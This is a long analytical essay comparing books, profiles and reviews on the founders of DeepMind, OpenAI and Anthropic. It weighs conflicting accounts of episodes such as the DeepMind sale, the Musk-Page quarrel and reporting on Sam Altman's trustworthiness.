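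Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In the Times history, the Hinton auction changed his mind, because it showed him how much richer companies would pay for researchers. He and his co-founders then set two conditions for a sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. (The price in Fortune (2023) is $500 million.)

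This story makes the founders look good because they appear to have given up money for safety, and its most likely sources are the founders or people close to them. The conditions did lead to a board, which first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, according to three people who spoke to the Times. Isaacson writes that the board never met again and that Musk thought it worthless.

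Isaacson also writes that Musk's disappointment with the board led him to host dinners on AI safety and to seek a meeting with President Obama, which took place in May 2015. If the Times has the right date, the board had not met by then. The Times gives an exact day and has three sources, so Isaacson, or Musk in talking to him, probably put the events in the wrong order.

### Safety as one trouble among several

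Metz's *Genius Makers* puts most of its material on danger in the last third, under the title "Turmoil", which covers faked videos, biased training data, Google's work for the Pentagon, facial recognition in China and Musk's warnings about superintelligence. A chapter called "Religion" discusses the possibility of AGI, and in it the roboticist Sergey Levine says that believing in AGI took a leap of faith. Metz treats the alignment problem as one of several troubles, while Brian Christian had devoted a whole book to it a few months earlier.

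He had reasons to be wary of grand predictions. His first chapter, reprinted on Random House's *Genius Makers* page, describes a 1958 demonstration by Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell professor. Rosenblatt's early neural network learned to tell whether a card had a mark on the left or the right. The next morning The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he himself had told one of them that such a machine would travel into space.

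Metz told Weights & Biases that the dispute over AGI was "a religious argument", because people with the same knowledge and experience disagreed so strongly. That is a poor reason for the label, since economists with the same training also disagree about the next recession and their disagreement isn't called religious. He also said, "My aim is not to judge," but calling a chapter "Religion" is a judgement. The Financial Times, by contrast, complained that he had left the labs' ambition to build AGI "largely unchallenged". Metz seems to have hidden his own forecast well, since his interviewer thought the ending questioned AGI, while Kirkus Reviews found "a convincing case" in *Genius Makers* that genuine AI was on the horizon.

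### Who gets the credit

The Washington Post's reviewer, also on the Book Marks page, admitted that Metz had left people out and overlooked contributions, but thought this would bother only readers who already knew the story. Some scientists have been bothered. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who appears in the book, has argued for years that Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio receive credit that belongs to earlier researchers, including himself. One dispute is over *backpropagation*, the standard method for working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that the computer can adjust that connection. Hinton, who co-wrote a famous 1986 paper on the method, has replied to Schmidhuber that he never claimed to have invented it and that people in other fields invented it first.

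The talent-race plot makes this problem worse, because it follows the people companies paid the most for. Hinton's team trained its 2012 network on more than a million pictures from ImageNet, a collection Fei-Fei Li's research group had assembled and thousands of online workers had labelled. The network could not have learned without their work, but they had no part in the auction.

The Financial Times also wanted more about the "sea of dudes" problem, meaning the consequences of having mostly men build the technology. Metz partly answered this on the podcast, where he pointed out that Timnit Gebru is a character in the book, in conflict with Amazon, and that her later clash with Google followed the same pattern. He also defended his focus on personalities, writing in the acknowledgements that the book is "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it". That is a fair description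 of his aim, but it doesn't explain why he chose these people.

### The quarrel between Musk and Page

In the best-known story about OpenAI's origins, Musk argued about AI at a party with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and then its chief executive, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told a jury on 28 April 2026 that this was the reason OpenAI exists, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* has the fullest version of his words.

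By then, the story had been in print for more than eight years. The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at the party, described the argument in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book about the future of AI. Isaacson and the Times reporters each retold it in 2023.

| Account | Date of the quarrel | Likely source | Page's reported view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 18 July 2015 | His own memory | Digital life is the natural next step and will almost certainly turn out well if people leave it free |
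| Isaacson | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Musk | Machines that surpass people would be the next stage of evolution |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | Two unnamed guests | People will merge with machines, and the best kind of intelligence will win |
| Musk's testimony, in Dawn | 2015 | His own memory | It would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as AI survived |

The first three accounts place the quarrel in California's Napa Valley. The insult appears as "specieist", "specist" and "speciesist", a minor difference because people were writing down a spoken word. The date matters more, because Isaacson uses the quarrel to explain why Musk was dismayed to hear, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. A quarrel in July 2015 can't explain his dismay, because Google had by then owned DeepMind for a year and a half, but it could have helped to cause the founding of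 OpenAI a few months later.

The evidence favours 2015. Tegmark gave an exact date only two years later. The Times reporters identified the occasion as Musk's 44th birthday, which fell in 2015, and Musk gave that year in court. Musk and Page may also have argued at a party in 2013, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. But Isaacson more likely misdated the 2015 argument.

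Page's position also becomes harsher in Musk's telling. In Tegmark's account, Page defends an optimistic theory and worries that "AI paranoia" will delay a good future or that the military will take over the technology. He accuses Musk of speciesism "at times" during a long debate. The Times reports this as a single insult at the climax of the evening. In Musk's testimony, Page accepts human extinction. Nobody else reports him saying that on the night, though perhaps he said it on another occasion. None of these accounts gives Page's own version.

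Only Musk and Tegmark have described the quarrel under their own names from direct memory. The Times reporters spoke to two guests, one of whom could be Tegmark, so the story has three or four witnesses if both guests heard the argument. The trial coverage adds no witnesses, since Courthouse News and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) were reporting the same testimony. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* all came out after the 2023 accounts, and any retelling in them strengthens the story only if the writer found another guest.

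Tegmark is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. But he wrote long before the lawsuit, liked Page and presented Page's views with some sympathy, so there is little reason to doubt that the argument happened or that Page used the word.

Whether it led to OpenAI's founding is less certain, and Musk is the main witness. He testified under oath, but he was recalling events from eleven years earlier, and the story suited his case. If he had founded OpenAI to be what he called "the opposite of Google", its turn towards profit looked like a betrayal. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes".

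Musk was certainly worried about AI before the party. In November 2014 he told Zuckerberg and several Facebook researchers over dinner that AI was dangerous, according to LeCun, who was there. Sam Altman had his own reasons for starting a lab. In an email of 25 May 2015, almost two months before the quarrel, he suggested to Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first. The email later became an exhibit in the lawsuit.

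Accounts also differ on why Musk and Page's friendship ended. The Times reporters say the two stopped speaking soon after the party. Fortune, drawing on Isaacson, says the real break came when Musk hired Sutskever away from Google, which had bought his services in the 2012 auction. In that version, OpenAI was the cause of the break rather than a result of it.

LeCun's story about the dinner comes from *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018). The article covers Musk's fears and the founding of OpenAI, but it presents Zuckerberg as Musk's opponent and never mentions Page, although Tegmark's book had come out the year before. Five years later, Metz and his colleagues began their history of the same events with Musk and Page beside a fire pit.

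## Why are these histories told as contests between founders?

Like Metz and his colleagues, later authors built this history around rivals. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) pairs Sam Altman with Demis Hassabis. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis, with Musk, Altman and Google's managers as his opponents at different times. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) adds Dario Amodei of Anthropic and follows three labs through their leaders' quarrels.

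A feud is a convenient plot because it gives a reporter characters and a reason events happened when they did. It also implies that the companies acted as they did largely because of who ran them. Olson and Mallaby both report much that doesn't fit this explanation.

### Two founders, one outcome

Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, pairs Hassabis with Altman. *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* (Hiltzik, 2024) compares her structure to *Parallel Lives*, in which the ancient writer Plutarch paired famous Greeks with famous Romans. Hassabis is the London chess champion and games designer who hoped AI would make profound discoveries about science and even God. Altman grew up in St. Louis and rose through Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups.

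In Olson's account, both men wanted to build AGI for the good of humanity and repeatedly tried to keep their labs independent, but one ended up serving Google's commercial aims and the other Microsoft's. According to the Financial Times journalist Andrew Hill in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, her view is that corporate interests had "corralled" them. The technology writer Wendy Grossman was blunter in netwars' *Supremacy* (2024), writing that they fought the money, "and the money won".

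Pairing the two men makes this argument stronger than a single biography could. Hassabis wanted machines to teach themselves through games and then do science, while Altman wanted to solve practical problems and make everyone richer. Hassabis had started an ordinary company with investors, and Altman a nonprofit. If two such different people end up in the same position, the likely cause is something they shared. Olson identifies it as the cost of data, computing power and leading researchers, which universities and ordinary venture capital could not afford. So although she tells the story as a rivalry, her evidence suggests that this cost mattered more than the differences between the two men.

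One of her episodes complicates the idea that money won. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was furious to discover that his company's 5,000 AI staff lagged well behind OpenAI, which had fewer than 200 people. Grossman explained this with an old rule of software engineering that adding people to a project increases the time they spend talking to one another. But the episode also shows that Microsoft needed a partner because, even with its money, computers and large staff, it could not match a small group that had bet early on large language models.

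On safety, Olson is most concerned about harm that AI already does. Her publisher's summary on BookBrowse says the founders were ignoring the real threat, the spread of "flawed and biased technology" for profit. Grossman took from the book that researchers who study bias, discrimination and the treatment of data workers receive 1% or less of the funding that goes to safety work on superintelligence. That ratio depends heavily on what one counts, since companies and universities also pay for research on bias without calling it ethics. Olson does accept that the founders' ideals were sincere at first, though. The Kirkus review of *Supremacy* describes the book as tracking the "gradual erosion of their idealism".

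Events since 2024 support her account of Hassabis. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he insisted that Google not use the lab's technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google removed a promise about weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles. Hassabis co-signed the company's explanation, which argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which DeepMind develops, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

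Olson's account fits OpenAI less well now. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had done so. Labs still need enormous sums, as Olson argued, but they no longer have to get them from a technology giant such as Microsoft or Google.

*Supremacy* won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award for 2024. Diplomatic Courier praised Olson for going beyond personality politics to the finances. Hiltzik admired the portraits and thought Musk came across far more vividly than in Isaacson's biography. But he complained that she took about half the book to consider seriously whether AI was overhyped, and he thought the technology might yet "fizzle out". That doubt has held up poorly, since two years later the labs were competing over systems that write software on their own. His complaint about the delay is still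 fair, because readers who learn which lab is ahead still don't know whether the technology is worth having.

### The biography of Hassabis

Mallaby had already written well-regarded books on hedge funds, the World Bank and venture capital when he asked Hassabis for access, the week before ChatGPT came out. They eventually talked for more than thirty hours. *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, an announcement by his employer, the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the book's central question: "He wants to do good, but can he be good?" Mallaby thinks Hassabis wants scientific enlightenment rather than money or power, but he doubts that good intentions are enough to control what Hassabis is building.

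The twenty chapters of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* run in order from Hassabis's childhood to 2025, and "Out of Eden" covers the founding of OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would join a single team and build AGI carefully together. At the 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, he explained the lab's plans to a group that included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Within months both were backing a competitor, OpenAI. GreaterWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby as writing that for believers in the single team this "represented the Fall". Hassabis was also angry because he thought his guests had used what they heard to "double-cross him".

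Altman emailed Musk about a rival to Google almost three months before the meeting, so the idea of a competitor didn't come from the meeting. This complicates the story, but it may make Musk look worse, since he attended knowing what Altman had proposed. Musk told the jury that his quarrel with Page led to OpenAI. The double-cross is how Hassabis saw it, and his biographer spent many hours listening to him.

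Mallaby is at his best on what became of Hassabis's safeguards. After the board's only meeting, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to win DeepMind some independence from Google. They failed, and Olson, who was then at The Wall Street Journal, reported in May 2021 that Google had ended talks about a separate legal structure. Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain, reviewing the book for The Wire, an Indian news site, listed other experiments in governance that Mallaby found had failed:

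- an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work
- OpenAI's nonprofit board
- the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England
- Hassabis's hope for a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to oversee the last steps to AGI

By the end of the book, Hassabis has fallen back on trying to be in the room when people make the important decisions.

That position soon weakened. Mallaby called his last chapter before the epilogue "Comeback, and beyond", but in August 2026, five months after publication, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. By then Google had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that power was moving from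 London to California. Google disputed this, described Hassabis's new role as an expanded one, and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research freedom. Mallaby couldn't have known any of this in March, but a book that gives a living person's career an ending risks becoming outdated.

The book's treatment of Suleyman is harder to trust. Mohan and Chain write that Hassabis quietly ousted him using "the cover of a misconduct investigation" when a conversation could have been enough. Suleyman's account of leaving differs sharply, and Mohan and Chain felt that Mallaby had already made up his mind. Suleyman did talk to Mallaby, however, and some of what he said is unflattering to Hassabis. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) reports Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher and an old friend of Hassabis,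 told Mallaby that Hassabis's professed horror of manipulating people was real.

Mallaby was at first sceptical about AI risk. In The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, he recalled thinking that machines would have no reason to attack people because they had not evolved a survival instinct. Then he spent two hours in Geoffrey Hinton's kitchen in Toronto, and he now says the fears "are not overblown". Omohundro's argument about goals and resources was meant to answer Mallaby's original objection.

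Most reviewers liked Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Its publisher, Penguin, quotes John Thornhill of the Financial Times calling it the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date, and GreaterWrong's reviewer considered it a very good history of DeepMind. Digitopoly's review, written for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, praised Mallaby for explaining the technical ideas without mathematics.

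The most common complaint was that Mallaby is too impressed. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, enjoyed the life story but not the many references to God. The Popular Science Books blog's review, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), said Mallaby sometimes went into "fan mode". It said readers of the book might think AlphaFold had predicted every protein's shape perfectly. AlphaFold is the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

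The Critic went further and asked whether Hassabis really believes in AGI or is helping to sell a deception. The reviewer thought Mallaby had kept this doubt out of "the hero's journey". The question is reasonable to ask of any founder, but the review's arguments for doubting Hassabis are weak. The reviewer claims that few serious practitioners expect AGI soon, but the leaders of the main labs do. The reviewer also says AlphaFold has discovered no proteins, but DeepMind designed it to predict the shapes of proteins, not to find new ones.

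### Three leaders and their feuds

Roose, a longtime New York Times technology columnist who now writes for The Atlantic, covers a wider field. According to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), his book covers Anthropic's split from OpenAI, Altman's firing and return, and Google's attempt to catch up. He also visits the White House and the San Francisco houses where people who want to speed AI up argue with people who fear it. In a blurb on the same page, David Pierce of The Verge says the book is about how "a few executives, and the relationships between them" came to determine the future. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) also presents the feuds as driving the race.

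*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses Roose's view of the leaders from the book, interviews and podcasts. In this view, Amodei is the "survivalist", who believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must build it before reckless people do. Altman is the "seller", who is gifted at persuasion and believes completely in *scaling*, the idea that AI models keep improving as developers give them more data and computing power. Hassabis is the "scientist", who doubted scaling, expected scientists and world leaders to govern AI, and now has to compete in a race he never wanted.

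Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project. He also had reasons to worry about AI from his own work building it, since he had worked on the *CoastRunners* experiment. VandeHei therefore oversimplifies when he says that one can "fully trace" Amodei's warnings about AI to the bomb.

Explaining beliefs through biography can mislead readers, who may learn why someone finds a danger vivid and think they have learned whether it is real. Roose's approach is still useful for tracing the history of the concern. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that Roose reminds readers the executives have been fighting over possible catastrophe for a decade or more. Those fights began well before the executives had chatbots to sell, so it is hard to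 argue that they invented the worry to advertise them, although some may have found it useful later.

Some of the early praise for the book came from sources with a stake in its subject or author. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who endorsed it, joined Google in 2012 and has predicted AGI for decades. NPR makes a podcast with Roose, according to his website. VandeHei called the book a Rosetta Stone for understanding the three men. That is a fair description of its use to a chief executive who has to deal with them, but historians need to know more, including whether someone else in the same job would have behaved differently.

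### Where the plot comes from

Walter Isaacson endorsed both Roose's book and Mallaby's, and his own biographies are the obvious model. The chapter titles in Mallaby's book follow a very similar course to those in Isaacson's *Steve Jobs* (2011). *Steve Jobs* opens with "Childhood: Abandoned and Chosen". A later chapter is about Jobs's "reality distortion field", his colleagues' name for his ability to make people believe the impossible. After Apple forces him out, he returns in "The Second Coming". Mallaby's chapters include "Destiny", "The Jedi", "Out of Eden" and "Comeback, and beyond". Mallaby may not have borrowed this structure deliberately, because stories about a gifted child, a mission, a betrayal and a return are much older than Isaacson.

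Digitopoly's reviewer thought Hassabis's early life followed an arc "bordering on a trope". He played competitive chess at six, skipped a year of classes at ten to concentrate on it, and worked at a games company as a teenager. He identified with Ender Wiggin, the hero of a science fiction novel about a brilliant child whom adults train to save humanity from aliens.

In one often-repeated story, Hassabis's father told him to do his best. Hassabis took this to mean working to the point just before death, because otherwise he could not be sure he had done his best. Knowles repeats the story from the book, and Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis told it himself in April 2026, on a London stage beside Mallaby. The story probably describes how he thinks, but it is an adult's interpretation of his own childhood, and few other people could confirm or correct it. Reviews differ even on facts that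 should be easy to check. The Critic has him becoming a chess master at 11, and Knowles has him becoming one by 13.

Biographers use a subject's childhood to make later events seem to follow from it. If Hassabis was always ruthless about winning, the race with OpenAI looks like part of his character. Mallaby told Axios (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026) that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "messianic" and consumed with winning, but added that successful founders are typically like that. If so, his rivals had the same trait, and it can't explain why Hassabis in particular did what he did.

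Charisma causes a similar problem. "The Jedi" seems to refer to Hassabis's power over other people, and Silver told Mallaby about his "Jedi-level charisma". A reviewer on GreaterWrong saw no sign of it. A former employee told Nolan that Hassabis was not a very inspiring leader and was "known but not seen"; Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California. These witnesses could all be honest, since Silver knew Hassabis as a friend and when DeepMind was small, while the former employee knew him as the head of a very large organisation. Biographers naturally talk most to people who have been close to their subject.

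### The Manhattan Project comparison

Roose's publisher calls the race to AGI the Manhattan Project of this century, a reference to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A listing at Agenda Bookshop recommends Roose's book to readers of *American Prometheus*, a biography of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. An early description of Mallaby's book on Books Mandala promised "Faustian bargains" and scientists who, like Oppenheimer, could not resist discovery.

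For Mallaby, the comparison is mainly about temptation. He called his introduction "The sweetness", after Hinton's admission to Nick Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Hinton was echoing Oppenheimer, who said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it. The reporter Khatchadourian heard Hinton say this in 2015, so Mallaby is repeating another writer's scene, unless Hinton also described it to him in Toronto. Mohan and Chain changed the wording slightly again, to "simply too sweet".

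Hassabis saw the Manhattan Project as a model. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded place until they had built a safe superintelligence. But the Manhattan Project was a single wartime programme under military command, with no shareholders, no products to launch and no competitor offering its physicists more money. Hassabis had a commercial owner and no authority over anyone outside his lab, so he could not stop Musk and Altman from starting another lab.

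Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and urged colleagues to keep their findings secret. Szilard feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so he drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that led President Roosevelt to start work on one. He later campaigned to restrain its use. In VandeHei's account, Amodei likewise believes that once people know a dangerous technology is possible, responsible people have to build it or lose to worse ones.

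People in a race can be wrong about their rivals. Germany turned out to be nowhere near an atomic bomb, and the Americans kept working on theirs after learning that. Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. GreaterWrong's reviewer also suspected that competition with China was more of an excuse than a cause, since Musk and Altman seem to have started the American race for unrelated reasons.

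The comparison with the Manhattan Project also doesn't support a history centred on founders. At its peak, the project employed around 130,000 people, and most of its money went into factories that produced uranium and plutonium. A biography of Oppenheimer leaves out nearly all of these people. If AI is comparable, its history should cover the power stations, chip factories and workers as well as the person in charge of the laboratory.

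### What a rivalry can explain

Rivalry explains the timing of companies' decisions well. The false rumour about Anthropic helps explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 instead of waiting several more months out of caution. Google then declared a "code red", and Pichai told DeepMind to turn to large language models. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In late 2025 OpenAI also declared a code red, because Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken its models. These sudden changes of plan would be hard to understand from a history of technical progress alone.

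Feuds explain some defections too. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements with its leadership, and took with them the knowledge they needed to compete. But Google's losses in 2026 had less to do with them. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Staff told Nolan that rivals were offering a lot of money, that people were frustrated at being behind, and that engineers wanted shares in companies about to go public. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned that month over the Pentagon deal.

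Authors can also choose a personal motive when several explanations are available. The Times history says DeepMind turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Zuckerberg would not accept its safety conditions. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg for failing to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. GreaterWrong's reviewer concluded that the sale was decided mainly by Google's credible promise of enough computing power. All three could be true, but the first makes Hassabis look principled and the second makes him look far-sighted, while the third would have applied to almost anyone trying to build the same thing.

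### Who is missing

Mallaby's book features many scientists, and Digitopoly's reviewer counted the friendships between Hassabis, Shane Legg, Jumper and Silver among its strengths, but noted that it omits the public money behind their field. Mallaby credits Fei-Fei Li with creating the ImageNet picture collection, for example, but leaves out the half a million dollars the US National Science Foundation gave her in 2009. The reviewer also wanted to know how discoveries become useful services. IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM then lost billions of dollars trying to sell it. A talented founder and a famous victory over human players don't explain why only some systems earn money.

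Mohan and Chain also found that Mallaby said little about the writers and artists whose work trained the models, and almost nothing about the workers who review the models' answers. People in poorer countries appear, if at all, as future beneficiaries. Olson does better because the treatment of data workers is part of her argument. Karen Hao interviewed entry-level workers around the world for *Empire of AI*, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. These workers are hard to fit into a story about founders because they rarely meet them.

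Chinese labs fit this kind of story just as badly. These histories usually present China as a reason for Americans and Britons to hurry, and they leave out the childhoods, motives and quarrels of its researchers. Yet Mohan and Chain describe the arrival of the Chinese lab DeepSeek as the sign that no small group could govern the race any longer. A reader who knows only about Altman, Amodei and Hassabis would not have expected Chinese labs to overtake Google, but according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, one or two of them had better models in August 2026 than the strongest one Google had released.

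Money and hardware are easier to include in a story about founders, because founders have to ask for them, but their effects last long after those meetings. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well even without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. OpenAI, by contrast, expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and Hassabis told Axios that Google felt no immediate pressure to rush into advertising as OpenAI was doing.

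Governments and employees appear occasionally in these histories. Roose reports from the White House and Mallaby writes about the Bletchley summit, but governments and employees have had more influence since the period Mallaby covers. More than 580 Google employees asked Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal, and DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

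### Did a few people decide?

Mallaby defends his approach by arguing that a "remarkably small number of people" are willing a new kind of intelligence into the world. A lot of evidence supports this. A few founders and investors decided to start OpenAI, Hassabis and his co-founders decided to sell DeepMind to Google, and a handful of executives decided when to release ChatGPT. Digitopoly's reviewer was frightened by how few people's preferences shaped decisions about safety. If power is this concentrated, reporters are right to study the people who hold it.

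Writers still disagree about how much would have changed with different people. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, which is an awkward position for a biographer, because if someone was going to start the race anyway, Hassabis's character matters mainly to how it felt to be in it. GreaterWrong's reviewer was not convinced, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. This reviewer and Digitopoly's also disagree about whether DeepMind could have stayed independent. Digitopoly's could hardly imagine an alternative to selling, given how little money was available in London. GreaterWrong's thought OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that staying independent was difficult but possible. However, both companies raised their money later, when investors had seen much more of what AI could do, and OpenAI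 relied heavily on Microsoft.

The Pentagon's 2026 agreements come closer to a fair test of how much founders matter, because several companies faced a similar choice at about the same time. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals for classified use, although their leaders have little in common. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain by commercial incentives alone. A reader who knew only the founders' ideals might have expected DeepMind to refuse too, but by then Google made that decision.

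## What do the biographies and profiles of Sam Altman establish?

If founders matter as much as those books suggest, it also matters whether people can believe them. Reporters have pressed that question hardest about Sam Altman. Tad Friend profiled him for The New Yorker in 2016, and Elizabeth Weil for New York magazine in 2023. Keach Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, followed in May 2025. In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, asking in the headline whether the man who "may control our future" can be trusted.

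### How the question changed

When Friend profiled Altman, Altman was running Y Combinator and OpenAI was less than a year old. Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, called the profile remarkable. SFist (2016) found in it "a slightly stilted savant" who swore about a blogger's assumption that he had Asperger's, then admitted he could see why the blogger thought so. Paul Graham, who had handed Y Combinator over to Altman, told Friend, "I think his goal is to make the whole future." The New Atlantis later repeated the line, which could be read as praise or a warning. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2016, so readers could find such ambition interesting without deciding whether they trusted it.

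By September 2023 ChatGPT had made Altman famous, and Fortune (2023) reported that his own influence startled him. Weil's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) repeats his remark to Friend that if he weren't involved in AI, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Seven years and "much media training later", Weil wrote, Altman had softened his manner. The profile opens with Altman on a San Francisco stage beside Jack Kornfield, a Buddhist teacher who had meditated with him and had come to vouch for his character. Weil asked how safe people should feel with Altman, and the magazine asked in its introduction to the article, "Do we know enough about him?"

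Less than two months later OpenAI's board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Journalists had doubts about him before the firing, but it changed the focus of those doubts. Friend had been curious about how far Altman's ambition went, and Weil about whether his power was safe. Hagey, Farrow and Marantz had a formal accusation of dishonesty to investigate. By then many of his colleagues had left OpenAI, and some had kept notes.

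### Loopt and Y Combinator

Hagey's main finding is that people complained about Altman in similar terms long before OpenAI. His first company, Loopt, made a phone app that showed people where their friends were, and he reportedly sold it for $43 million, according to Warner in *Sam Altman on Y Combinator, Loopt & Work Habits*. Much of Loopt's senior management told the board that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true", according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted in Transformer. Later, a dozen of its senior leaders asked for a new chief executive.

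The complaint that a dozen Loopt managers made to the board is good evidence that they distrusted Altman, because there were plenty of witnesses to it. It is weaker evidence that he lied, because that depends on what he said each time and what he knew when he said it. The managers are also valuable witnesses because they fell out with Altman before OpenAI existed, so they had no part in its later quarrels and no rival AI company to promote.

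The Y Combinator episode fits the pattern less well. Jessica Livingston, who founded the firm with Graham and others, was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time Altman was spending on OpenAI instead of his job, and reportedly did not speak to him for years. Her complaint was about divided loyalty, and perhaps secrecy, but nobody in the episode accuses him of saying something false. A partner at the firm defended him to Hagey as a moral person who avoids conflict, adding that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust".

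Graham has disputed The New Yorker's account of how Altman left Y Combinator. In *OpenAI #16*, a long review of the magazine's investigation, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Graham misdescribed the article and did not contradict what it actually said.

Hagey also describes how Altman used safety worries to promote Loopt. The company's app broadcast people's locations, which could help a stalker. Altman dealt with such fears by "running straight at" them. He talked widely about the dangers, then presented Loopt as the company with the strictest safeguards. In Washington he suggested that lawmakers could regulate the industry early, with Loopt helping them decide on the rules.

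At OpenAI he again described the dangers himself and asked for regulation. According to *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with Farrow and Marantz, Biden administration officials told the reporters that he urged them to go further than the president's executive order on AI. Meanwhile OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and it later backed an Illinois bill that would limit its own liability for serious harm, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports.

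The resemblance is strong evidence that Altman knew how to turn a danger into a selling point years before he had an AI company. It doesn't show that he invented the dangers, since location apps threatened privacy, and a founder who worried about that would have had good reason to build safeguards and boast about them.

Hagey's argument also benefits from hindsight. A biographer who starts work after a firing for dishonesty will look for earlier examples, and former colleagues who have read about the firing may remember old incidents differently. The Loopt complaints are less open to this objection because the managers made them at the time. The account of Altman's childhood is more open to it because some of it rests on his own memory. He told Hagey that as a boy in St. Louis he thought computers would someday learn to think, and there is little other evidence for this. The Common Reader's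 *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* quotes his brother Jack's summary of Altman's attitude, "I have to win, and I'm in charge of everything," but that description would fit many eldest children.

### What the 2026 investigation added

Farrow and Marantz spent more than a year on their article of about 16,000 words and interviewed over a hundred people. They obtained the memos that OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had compiled for the board. They also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he led safety work at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew.

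David Remnick, the magazine's editor, said in the radio interview that the reporters had spoken to Altman six times. Farrow said it was more than a dozen, counting the final fact check. Because of that check, the article follows many of the allegations with a denial, a different recollection or "Altman doesn't remember this."

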